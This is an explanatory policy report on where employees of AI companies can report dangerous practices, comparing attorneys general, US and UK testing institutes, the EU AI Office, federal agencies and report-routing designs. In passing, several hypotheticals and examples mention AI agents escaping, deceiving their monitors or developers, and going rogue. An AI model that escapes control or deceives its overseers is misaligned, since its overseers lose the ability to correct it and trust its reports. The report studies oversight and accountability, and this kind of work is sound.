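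In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicly urged people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices. California's office does not appear to have done the same. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) describes New York as "actively soliciting" such complaints. Complaints go through the New York office's existing whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous reports.

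The invitation is open to anyone with relevant inside knowledge. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the office's alert named no company or investigation. It cited several laws:

- The RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.
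- The SHIELD Act, which is already in force, requires companies to take reasonable care of people's data.
- The office also has general powers over fraud, privacy and hacking, and says these can extend to violations of federal law such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Using an agent to break into another company's computers might violate the last two, so New York did not have to wait for its AI law before asking for evidence.

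Reporting anonymously through the portal does not guarantee legal protection against retaliation. If their employer identifies them, employees in New York may have to rely on Labor Law 740, which generally requires a good-faith effort to notify the employer first. Someone who answered James's invitation without knowing this could lose a retaliation case. The office could reduce this risk by explaining the rule and its exceptions on the page where people submit reports.

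James's office has not announced any case that began with an AI worker's report. In November, two months after the appeal, James created an AI safety and enforcement unit called ASSET. It will enforce the RAISE Act and give technical help to the office's other investigators. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit, but the office is still hiring the rest of the team, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The unit also has to deal with scams, privacy and chatbots that endanger children, which will leave it less time for catastrophic risk.

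The RAISE Act adds a second recipient. According to the insurance and risk publisher IRMI, a state office must give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) places this office in the Department of Financial Services. A report must include the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. This process suits an employee who knows that an agent escaped on a certain day. The bioweapon tester, who wants to prevent a disaster, has no incident date to give and would do better to use the attorney general's portal.

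Only New York's attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act in court. If her office decides not to act on a report, the employee can't sue the company under that law.

### An elected recipient

Attorneys general depend on voters for their jobs, or on politicians in states where the office is appointed, but not on AI companies. This affects which reports they are likely to pursue. A harm that voters can easily understand makes a better case than a test transcript about a disaster that has not happened.

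Before California sued over the Hugging Face breach, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to children and adults. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told Reuters that harm from AI and social media was "the consumer protection fight of our time" and affected "all of our children". These cases had identifiable victims and may be entirely justified, but an office that assigns its few AI specialists to them has less time for a whistleblower's confidential memo.

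California's suit is a partial exception because it concerns how a company tests models, which few voters think about, but Bonta brought it after a breach that was already in the news. The California Department of Justice's *Read the California DOJ Weekly Newsletter* (2026) opened with the case six days later, and Bonta promised readers that when companies endanger the public, "my office will step in". The suit does not show whether the office would have acted on a private warning before the breach, when a successful intervention would have gone unnoticed.

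Political ambition can also help a whistleblower. An attorney general of either party who wants to be seen confronting a powerful company has a reason to read reports about it. Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic one have both sued OpenAI. In November 2025, Bonta and 35 other attorneys general from both parties opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to the California Department of Justice. An employee whose own state's office seems uninterested might look for a more eager one elsewhere, but SB 53 names only California's, so the same bioweapon memo sent to Florida would not have the law's protection.

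Voters can't reward an attorney general for handling confidential reports well if they know nothing about those reports. California's first annual report on employees' warnings, due from January 2027, should give voters some information. If only a few people have reported, anonymizing may leave little to publish, but even a count would show whether AI workers are using the channel.

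## Would an AI safety institute or specialist AI office be a better recipient?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its staff could probably understand the bioweapon transcripts more easily than a state attorney general's lawyers, but an institute usually has no power over the company that built the model. A specialist regulator, such as the EU AI Office, supervises AI companies under a law and can fine those that break it. People easily confuse the two because both employ AI experts, but a whistleblower can expect very different results from each.

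### The American testing center

In 2026 the US government renamed its institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is also the title of its official web page. The center is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It evaluates American and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, helps to write voluntary standards, and serves as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. Its listed duties do not include taking reports from company employees, and it does not appear to have a channel for them.

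The center's evaluators would know how to interpret the tester's memo. In May 2026 it signed new testing agreements with three developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what a model can do. If the tester's company had done this, CAISI might be able to repeat the biology tests instead of relying on the transcripts.

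But the center is small and unsettled. It gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), and the head of NIST has filled in since. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That bill would be a natural place to say whether the center should take reports from insiders.

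CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Formally, it reports to NIST's director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to one of its offices informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the center's findings to please technology companies, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. Whistleblowers have more reason to worry about softened findings, because the company they accuse may have friends in the White House.

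The center has also stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, though it still issues draft guidance for public comment. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Without them, the tester might never learn whether CAISI had confirmed the findings.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute has about eight times the budget of the American center, according to ABC News, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. The British institute could therefore probably give a difficult memo more attention.

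Britain's AI safety institute is no more able than CAISI to stop a release. When the British government created the institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. Like CAISI, the institute tests unreleased models because developers let it, and it does not appear to run a reporting channel for their employees.

British whistleblowing law protects outside reports most clearly when they go to a prescribed person, a recipient on an official list. The AI Security Institute does not appear to be on that list, so an employee who reported to it would probably have to meet stricter conditions to be protected from retaliation. Ministers could add the institute without a new act of Parliament.

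### Could a whistleblower's report cost an institute its access?

Suppose CAISSI accepts the bioweapon memo and asks the company about the test results. The company chose to let CAISSI test its models and could presumably stop. Even if it continued, it could send its next model later, leave the safeguards on, or tell its engineers to say less to evaluators. CAISSI would then have learned about one dangerous model but would know less about later ones.

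It is hard to know how likely companies are to withdraw from testing if an institute takes whistleblower reports, because no institute seems to have tried it. A company that withdrew just after an accusation would look guilty, and it might not want to offend a government that buys its products. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support. Large developers evidently see some value in government testing, though perhaps partly because the testers do not accuse them of anything.

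The conflict can do harm even if no company threatens to leave. A director who depends on the goodwill of a few developers has a reason to put an awkward report aside, and nobody outside the institute would know. A separate intake team would help, but the director would still decide what to do with a serious report.

Institutes may receive warnings from insiders even if they do not want to be recipients. Engineers and evaluators talk during joint tests, and an engineer might mention that the company plans to release a stronger version than the one it sent for testing. Institutes therefore need a rule for such conversations. At a minimum, evaluators should explain that telling them may not count as a protected report, and say who can receive one.

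### Would the law protect a report to CAISSI?

SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority". CAISI is federal, but a company could argue that it is not an authority because it has no power over the company. A court might well reject that argument, since California's lawmakers could have written "regulator" if they had meant one. The tester could still avoid this risk by writing to the attorney general instead.

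The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect outside reports only if they go to Congress, the US attorney general, a regulator or a law enforcement agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency, so the bill as written might leave out the part of the federal government that knows most about AI models. Adding CAISI to the bill by name would fix this.

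The federal trade-secret immunity would probably cover a confidential memo to CAISSI, but only if it reported a suspected violation of law.

### How the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool works

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the main chatbots. In November 2025 it opened the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI advised the Office on the channel's policies, so it isn't neutral, but its account is unusually detailed.

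Suppose that the bioweapon tester works in the company's Paris office. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The tester checks that they are eligible. The tool is for people with a professional connection to the company, and Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The tester doesn't need to have a safety job, as they would to report a catastrophic risk under SB 53.
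2. They check that the subject fits. The tool takes reports about possible breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, by providers of general-purpose models or of AI systems that the Office supervises. The Commission also welcomes information about other activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", so the tester does not have to find the right article of the law first.
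3. They write the report in any of the EU's official languages and attach documents. They can leave out their name.
4. They return to a secure inbox, where the European Commission lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions while staying anonymous.
5. Three designated members of staff receive the report. According to AIWI, they need the tester's consent before they share identifying information with third parties.
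6. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The Office also advises on the process and suggests where to take a report outside its remit. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes that reports about less powerful systems may belong with national agencies. Some member states have been slow to set up these agencies. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their contact points for AI supervision, which were due the previous August, according to the Chinese-language news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

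AIWI says the confidentiality promises sound good but that it cannot verify them in practice. As with any anonymous mailbox, the Office's questions to the company about a report sent through the tool could also reveal who wrote it.

The Office's great advantage for the tester is that its remit covers the danger itself. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) includes biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among those risks. Releasing the model despite the test results could well be a violation in the EU, even though it might break no law in California. The Office may have a weaker case if the company uses a model only internally, because the Act mostly regulates what companies put on the European market.

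### What changed on August 2, 2026

For the tool's first eight months, the regulator that ran it could not enforce most of its rules. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate developers, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The AI Office can now demand documents, request access to a model, evaluate it, and order the developer to fix problems. According to 高, it can also make a developer withdraw a model from the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, that would be $300 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

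The Office started using these powers quickly. On August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to several model providers and covered their general compliance, so a whistleblower probably did not prompt them.

Protection against retaliation was due to start on the same day. When the tool opened, the Commission warned that no law protected users whose employers punished them for breaking a nondisclosure agreement (quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*). It said the EU Whistleblower Directive would cover reports about breaches of the AI Act from August 2. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, but not proof. AIWI argues that the Directive already covered the AI Act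 as a product safety law, which could matter to anyone who reported before August.

The Directive works through national laws. If the company fired the Paris tester, the tester would rely on French law and French courts, since the AI Office cannot give anyone their job back.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began on time, and the Omnibus does not appear to have moved the date for whistleblower protection. But if an employee reports a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the company may not yet have broken any rule in force.

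### Has the tool worked?

The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, so the evidence is mostly indirect, and some of it is discouraging. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The whistleblower tool had been open for almost eight months by then. If he is right, either nobody inside OpenAI had used it to warn the Office, or the warning had not reached the people who needed it.

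An employee who wrote to the Office in Brussels that spring would have had little legal protection, and the Office could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything, so this case is not a fair test of the tool as it works now. The next serious incident will be a better test.

The Office may also struggle to keep up. Stan counts 36 people in the unit with the new powers, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) counts 38. The unit has to supervise every major developer that sells in Europe, and most of those developers have far more engineers than the unit has staff.

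### Reporting from California to Brussels

People outside the EU may use the tool too. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if they cannot find an expert recipient at home. AIWI points out that whistleblowers abroad often report to American authorities. In 2021 the SEC paid 20% of its whistleblower awards to people outside the United States.

The bioweapon tester in California may have little legal protection when reporting to a European authority. According to AIWI, EU protection against retaliation covers only people whose employment contracts fall under EU law. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities as recipients, and California's older law concerns violations of American law. The federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to European ones. AIWI says an American might qualify for the SEC's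 protection if the company misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure.

The tester would therefore depend almost entirely on anonymity, which offers little protection when so few people could have written the memo. They would be safer sending the transcripts to California's attorney general. With a lawyer's help, they might also be able to tell the AI Office which records to request from the company, without enclosing anything confidential.

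### Why the complaints tool is no substitute

The AI Office runs two other reporting routes, so an employee could easily open the wrong form. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares them.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the company | Possible breaches by providers of general-purpose models, or in AI systems the Office supervises; other serious dangers | Yes |
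| Complaints tool | Any person or organization | AI systems that only the Office supervises, such as those built into the largest online platforms | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model | The model provider's duties, including safety duties for the most advanced models | No |

The complaints tool requires a name and contact details. The European Commission also excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, so the tool would not cover the bioweapon memo even if the tester were willing to give their name. An independent researcher who found the same danger in a published model seems to have no suitable route, because they are neither connected to the company nor building a product on its model.

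Giving a name can be risky because, under the privacy statement for the downstream channel, the accused company can see the complaint file to defend itself, and the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file. Even if the report was anonymous, a company facing a large fine would want to see the evidence. The Office could protect the whistleblower by using the report only to guide its investigation and building its case on documents it obtained from the company.

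### Attorneys general and institutes on five criteria

The table compares California's attorney general with CAISSI, and adds the EU AI Office as an example of a specialist regulator.

| Criterion | California's attorney general | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Does not depend on AI companies, but has to win elections | Needs companies' cooperation; increasingly close to the White House | Can demand access by law, so needs less cooperation |
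| Technical skill | Building an AI program; has announced that it is hiring an AI expert | Specialists in biology, cyberattacks and AI agents | A unit of about 36 people, with outside scientific advisers |
| Power to act | Can subpoena and sue, if a law applies | None over companies | Can demand documents and access, order corrections and impose fines |
| Confidentiality | Covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests; no promise of anonymity in SB 53 | Handles secret models, but has no published rules for insiders' reports | Anonymous inbox; needs consent to share a whistleblower's identity |
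| Speed | No deadline for a reply | Could judge evidence quickly, but has no duty to answer | Promises feedback within three to six months |

The attorney general is the better recipient for the tester's report, although CAISI is better at judging a test transcript. SB 53 names the attorney general, who can also compel the company to produce evidence. CAISI could confirm everything in the memo but could only ask the company to delay the release.

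The AI Office is the best recipient of the three for someone who works in the EU. It can receive reports about developers and still test their models, because a developer that refuses access risks a fine. Lawmakers who want a testing institute to receive reports should therefore first give it a legal right to test models. None of the three is reliably fast enough for a model due for release next week.

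### Could a legal authority and a technical body work together?

A legal authority could receive the report and ask a technical body to explain it. The tester would send the memo to California's attorney general, which would preserve SB 53's protection. The attorney general's lawyers would remove the tester's name and ask CAISI whether the transcripts showed a real danger. CAISI would answer a scientific question without accusing anyone, and the lawyers would decide what to do.

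In the EU, the AI Office and national authorities can already consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. But the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have described any case in which it assessed a whistleblower's evidence.

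An American version would be harder to arrange. CAISI has no evident duty to help a state, and because it serves as industry's contact point, it may not want to help California sue one of its partners. Its testing agreements might also limit what it can do with a company's model. Companies could become less cooperative if they learned that their evaluators also advised prosecutors, just as they could if CAISI received the report itself.

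Removing the tester's name might not hide their identity, either. CAISSI's biology specialists may know the company's small biology team personally and recognize whose work they are reading. To avoid this, CAISSI could repeat the test as part of a routine evaluation, without telling the company why. This would protect the tester well the first time, but companies would soon wonder what had prompted every unusual test.

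The attorney general could avoid some of these problems by hiring consultants, perhaps from universities, who would have no testing agreement to lose and could sign a strict confidentiality agreement with the state. But without access to the model, they would have only the transcripts to judge, unless the attorney general obtained more evidence from the company. Private organizations that evaluate models for developers have more experience, but they rely on those developers for access and often for permission to speak.

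Consulting a second body also takes time. If the release is five days away, a request that passes through two sets of lawyers may not be answered until after the release. The two bodies could agree in advance on a secure way to share evidence, a named contact on each side and a short deadline for urgent cases.

Even if CAISSI confirmed the danger the next morning, California's lawyers would still have to show that the release broke a law.

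## How should a report reach the right agency when several share responsibility?

No American agency has overall responsibility for the dangers of AI models. Several agencies share it, each enforcing its own laws, most of which Congress wrote long before chatbots were a concern. An employee who discovers one problem at an AI company may therefore have useful evidence for several agencies without knowing which can act on it.

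Suppose a researcher in California assesses biological risks for a large AI company. The company launches a model with a safety report, and the researcher finds that the report leaves out a test in which the model gave detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen. This researcher can show that the company didn't disclose the danger, while the tester with the bioweapon memo could show only that a model was dangerous.

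That makes it easier to find a law the company may have broken. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results no later than the launch (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, might consider the company's report deceptive. The SEC might take an interest if the company showed it to investors. Biosecurity officials would care most about the test result.

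The company may not have broken SB 53. The law lets a company cut details from a safety report to protect public safety, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. But the company must describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 also requires only summaries, and only of assessments made under the company's own safety framework, so a side experiment might not count. The researcher can help by telling investigators whether the company ran this test under its framework and where it keeps the results.

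### What can each regulator take up?

The table shows what the main federal agencies could do with a report from inside an AI company. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the powers of the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department in more detail.

| Agency | What it could take up | What it generally could not |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | False statements to investors; contracts that obstruct reports to the SEC; a public company's failure to disclose a serious cyberattack | A danger that the company has described honestly to investors |
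| FTC | False claims about a product's safety; hidden security weaknesses; other unfair treatment of consumers | A worrying test result, if the company neither misled nor harmed consumers |
| Justice Department | Fraud, hacking and other federal crimes | A risky but lawful release |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating patients | A general-purpose chatbot that the company does not offer for medical use |
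| Commerce Department's export-control bureau | Unlicensed exports of controlled chips, software or technical data | A dangerous model that the company releases without breaking export rules |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Reports of cyberattacks and software flaws | Ordering an AI company to fix or withdraw a model |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins | Advice about pathogens that a model writes |

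The pathogen result fits badly into this system. The Select Agent Program controls who may keep dangerous organisms, and the AI company has none. The FBI investigates people who try to make biological weapons, but the company's staff ran this test to find out what the model could do. Merken and Scarcella report that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behavior it discovers in testing, unless the behavior affects investors, consumers or private data, or falls under an industry-specific rule.

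It is easier to find an agency that can act on the missing test, because many agencies can punish false or misleading statements. A good lawyer would therefore probably tell the researcher to start with the omission, then explain that it matters because of the danger.

The FTC is an obvious federal recipient because it is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On October 14, 2026, it sent them document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). It asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and documents on privacy policies. It plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations later.

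An insider could save the FTC months by pointing out which advertisement contradicts which test result. But the demands went out 85 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the FTC may act too slowly when a model is already on sale. Its case would also be harder if the company had made no promises about biological safety. The FTC could argue that releasing the model was unfair to consumers, but most victims of a biological attack would not be the company's customers.

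### A safety complaint written for the SEC

The SEC has no power to judge whether an AI model is safe, but in 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers brought it a safety concern by complaining about contracts. Its Rule 21F-17(a) forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. According to Wilson and colleagues, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made employees give up rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required them to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

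The whistleblowers' complaint about OpenAI's contracts was well suited to the SEC, because its lawyers could compare a contract with a rule without understanding any AI model, and the contracts themselves were the evidence. Winning would make it easier for future employees to report a danger, but even a complete win would change only the contracts. Their other argument, that OpenAI misled investors by breaking its safety commitments, was closer to their real concern but harder to prove.

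The SEC was already interested in whether OpenAI had been honest with investors. The American Bankruptcy Institute carried a news report about a civil investigation that followed the board's statement in November 2023 that chief executive Sam Altman had not been "consistently candid". A person familiar with the investigation said the SEC had not identified a specific statement by Altman as misleading.

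The whistleblowers submitted their formal complaint in June 2024, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. In a letter dated July 1, they urged the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce the rule aggressively. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

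Wilson and colleagues described the case as still unresolved in June 2025. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the contracts since then. It may have investigated the complaint and closed the matter privately, but more than two years later, other AI employees can't tell whether the strategy worked.

The SEC still enforces the rule against other companies. In May 2026, it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). An AI company with similar agreements would have good reason to change them.

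The 2024 complaint may have had more effect in Congress, because the whistleblowers also gave the letter to Senator Grassley's office. Grassley (2024) cited the complaint when he questioned Altman on August 1, months before he introduced the federal bill.

### California's two offices

Under SB 53, companies report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, while covered employees report catastrophic risk to the attorney general or a federal authority. An earlier version of the bill put the attorney general in charge of incident reports as well, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

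The Tech Policy Press article *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* points out that SB 53 does not specify whether "attorney general" refers to California's or the US one. It almost certainly refers to California's, because the law requires the attorney general to send an annual report to the state Legislature. A whistleblower could probably write to either, since the US attorney general should count as a federal authority.

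The company would probably not have to tell Cal OES about the pathogen test. Most critical safety incidents involve actual harm, and the rest involve a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. A large developer must also regularly send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, but these summaries may not include a test of how a released model might help an outsider.

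The researcher might still find Cal OES first. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where companies and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The portal would be a poor choice for reporting the missing test, because SB 53 requires it to collect the reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the missing test probably doesn't qualify. Cal OES must also review companies' incident reports, but it only "may" review reports from the public.

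A report to Cal OES would also have less certain legal protection, because SB 53 does not list the office and California's older law might cover only the omission.

Neither office has to share the reports it receives with the other. According to AGORA's text, both "may transmit" incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

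This discretion could waste good evidence. Suppose a company tells Cal OES that an agent deceived its monitors once, and an employee tells the attorney general that it happened four times. Comparing the reports might reveal a violation that neither would reveal alone. LawAI recommends that the two offices work closely, which would be a good start, but lawmakers could require them to share reports about the same model.

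### Four ways to route the report

Lawmakers can route reports from AI employees in four main ways:

- A single intake office receives every report and sends it to the right agency.
- Under a "no wrong door" rule, any agency that receives a report it can't handle must forward it to one that can.
- With parallel filing, the whistleblower sends the same report to several agencies at once.
- The whistleblower chooses one agency, and no other agency has to become involved.

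The table follows the researcher's report about the missing pathogen test through each design.

| Design | Who may see the report | Where protection could lapse | How long transfers take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single intake office | Intake staff, then the agencies they choose | At the intake office, if lawmakers do not name it as a protected recipient | One transfer per agency; California's hotline sets no deadline |
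| No wrong door | The agency that receives it, then the agency that can act | When the new agency contacts the researcher directly | A "reasonable time" under EU law |
| Parallel filing | Every agency that gets a copy | At any agency that the law does not list | No transfer |
| Whistleblower's choice | The chosen agency | At the chosen agency, if the law does not list it | No transfer after a good choice; after a bad one, the researcher may have to start again |

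### A single intake office

Suppose California opens one intake office for all AI reports, and the researcher writes to it. A specialist there asks the attorney general's lawyers whether the company broke SB 53, and asks a biosecurity expert how dangerous the model's answers are. The lawyers don't need the details of the pathogen, the expert doesn't need the company's name, and only the intake office needs to know who the researcher is.

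If a report contains information that could help someone make a weapon, passing it from agency to agency would give more people the dangerous details. An intake office can instead send each agency only the part it needs.

One office can also connect reports from people who don't know about each other. After the Boeing whistleblower Joshua Dean died, ten more Boeing employees publicly disclosed concerns. Wilson and colleagues point out that each had observed safety hazards, but none could present the whole story because they didn't know about each other. If three AI companies left similar tests out of their reports, a single office would be more likely to notice than three agencies that each received one complaint.

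The disadvantage is that every report has to pass through the same office, even those an employee could have sent straight to the right agency. If that office has a backlog, or its director is friendly with the industry, all of the reports are delayed. Employees should therefore keep the right to report elsewhere.

California's closest equivalent to such an office is its whistleblower hotline, because the attorney general must refer calls to another agency. During the initial review, the attorney general or the agency that receives the referral must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. This gives the researcher more privacy than SB 53 does. But the law doesn't define when the initial review ends or set a deadline for the referral, so the researcher should ask about both before giving a name.

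The federal government has no equivalent for AI employees. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that includes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, told AI companies in October 2026 to report rogue behavior immediately. That instruction was for companies, and the group has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The group may therefore not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

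In November, the Justice Department launched a separate body called the Super Intelligence Task Force, whose stated aim is to stop bad actors from manipulating the technology (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). An employee could easily confuse the two. Writing to the FTC or the Justice Department by name would be safer, because each has clear legal powers.

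### No wrong door

Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, sending a report to the wrong agency should only delay it. Article 11 requires an authority that receives a report but has no competence to deal with the breach to pass the report securely to the competent authority within a reasonable time and to tell the whistleblower without delay.

Suppose the researcher works in Paris and mistakenly writes to the French privacy regulator. The regulator should acknowledge the report within seven days. It would then forward the report to an authority that supervises AI models, most likely the EU AI Office, and tell the researcher. Article 16 limits who may learn the researcher's name without consent, except in some investigations and court cases.

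The Directive does not define a "reasonable time". A regulator could take a month to pass on a report and argue that this was reasonable, and the model would meanwhile be on the market. A fixed limit of a few working days would be better for reports about immediate danger.

California's attorney general must refer hotline calls but is only permitted to forward a covered employee's report under SB 53. An employee who calls may therefore have a stronger claim to a referral than one who writes about the same concern. Lawmakers probably did not intend this difference, and could fix it by treating all reports the same way. Until they do, an employee could call the hotline first and offer to send documents afterward.

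Forwarding also creates a legal risk for the researcher. Suppose the attorney general sends the report to the state's public health department, and a scientist there calls the researcher to ask about the model's answers. SB 53 does not name the health department as a recipient, so the researcher might have no protection for a reply that describes only the danger and not the omission.

The researcher can reduce this risk by answering through the attorney general's office. Lawmakers could solve the problem better by protecting communications with any agency that receives the report through an official referral, including follow-up conversations.

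### Parallel filing

The researcher could send the report simultaneously to California's attorney general, who can enforce SB 53, and to the FTC, which can investigate deceptive claims. Neither agency would have to wait for the other to transfer the report, and if one was slow or uninterested, the other could still act.

The researcher could also send a copy to the SEC if there was evidence that the company had misled investors. But each copy needs its own legal basis, and legal protection for sending one does not automatically cover the others.

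Each additional copy also adds people who could reveal the researcher's identity. If two agencies ask the company about the same obscure test in the same week, managers will quickly suspect an insider. Each agency might also assume the other is leading the investigation. The researcher can make this less likely by telling each agency who else has the report and what each might do with it.

Once several recipients have a report, the whistleblower has less control over how public it becomes. In 2024, Grassley's office shared the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter to the SEC with a news agency, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter did not name the whistleblowers, and they may have welcomed the publicity. The pathogen researcher might prefer to keep a report private, because publishing it could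 help someone repeat the test.

The researcher can limit the damage by leaving the model's answers out of the copies. The name and date of the test, its general result and the location of the company's records should be enough to start an investigation. The attorney general can then demand the answers from the company and decide who needs to read them.

### Leaving the choice to the whistleblower

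Choosing a single agency can work well if the researcher has a good lawyer. The lawyer would probably pick California's attorney general, because only that office can seek SB 53's civil penalties. The report would go straight to the agency with the best legal case, and as few people as possible would see it. The researcher could also avoid an agency that seemed too close to the company.

Without a lawyer, the researcher might choose the SEC because OpenAI's whistleblowers did. If the company had never used the safety report to raise money, the SEC might have no case, and it might set the complaint aside without telling California about the missing test. Since regulators often keep investigations secret, the researcher could wait a year before realizing that nobody was investigating.

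Letting employees choose which agency to report to is more useful if agencies must forward misdirected reports. A well-advised researcher could then go straight to the attorney general, while a less experienced one who mistakenly went to the SEC would still have their report sent to the right agency.

### When the company punishes the researcher

If managers work out who sent the report and demote the researcher, in many American industries the demotion becomes a separate case at a different agency. For example, an airline mechanic who reports a dangerous aircraft may deal with two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigates the safety problem and can punish the airline, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates the retaliation.

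This division leaves aircraft safety to the FAA and the employment dispute to OSHA, so each agency works within its expertise. But the mechanic has only 90 days to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA, according to Wilson and colleagues. Someone who spent four months helping the FAA and assumed that this covered both cases could miss the deadline.

A mechanic who reports only the retaliation makes a less serious mistake, because aviation law requires the Labor Department to notify the FAA of the complaint and its allegations. The FAA can then look into the hazard. OSHA may still be very slow. After its long investigation of John Barnett's complaint against Boeing, another three years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath.

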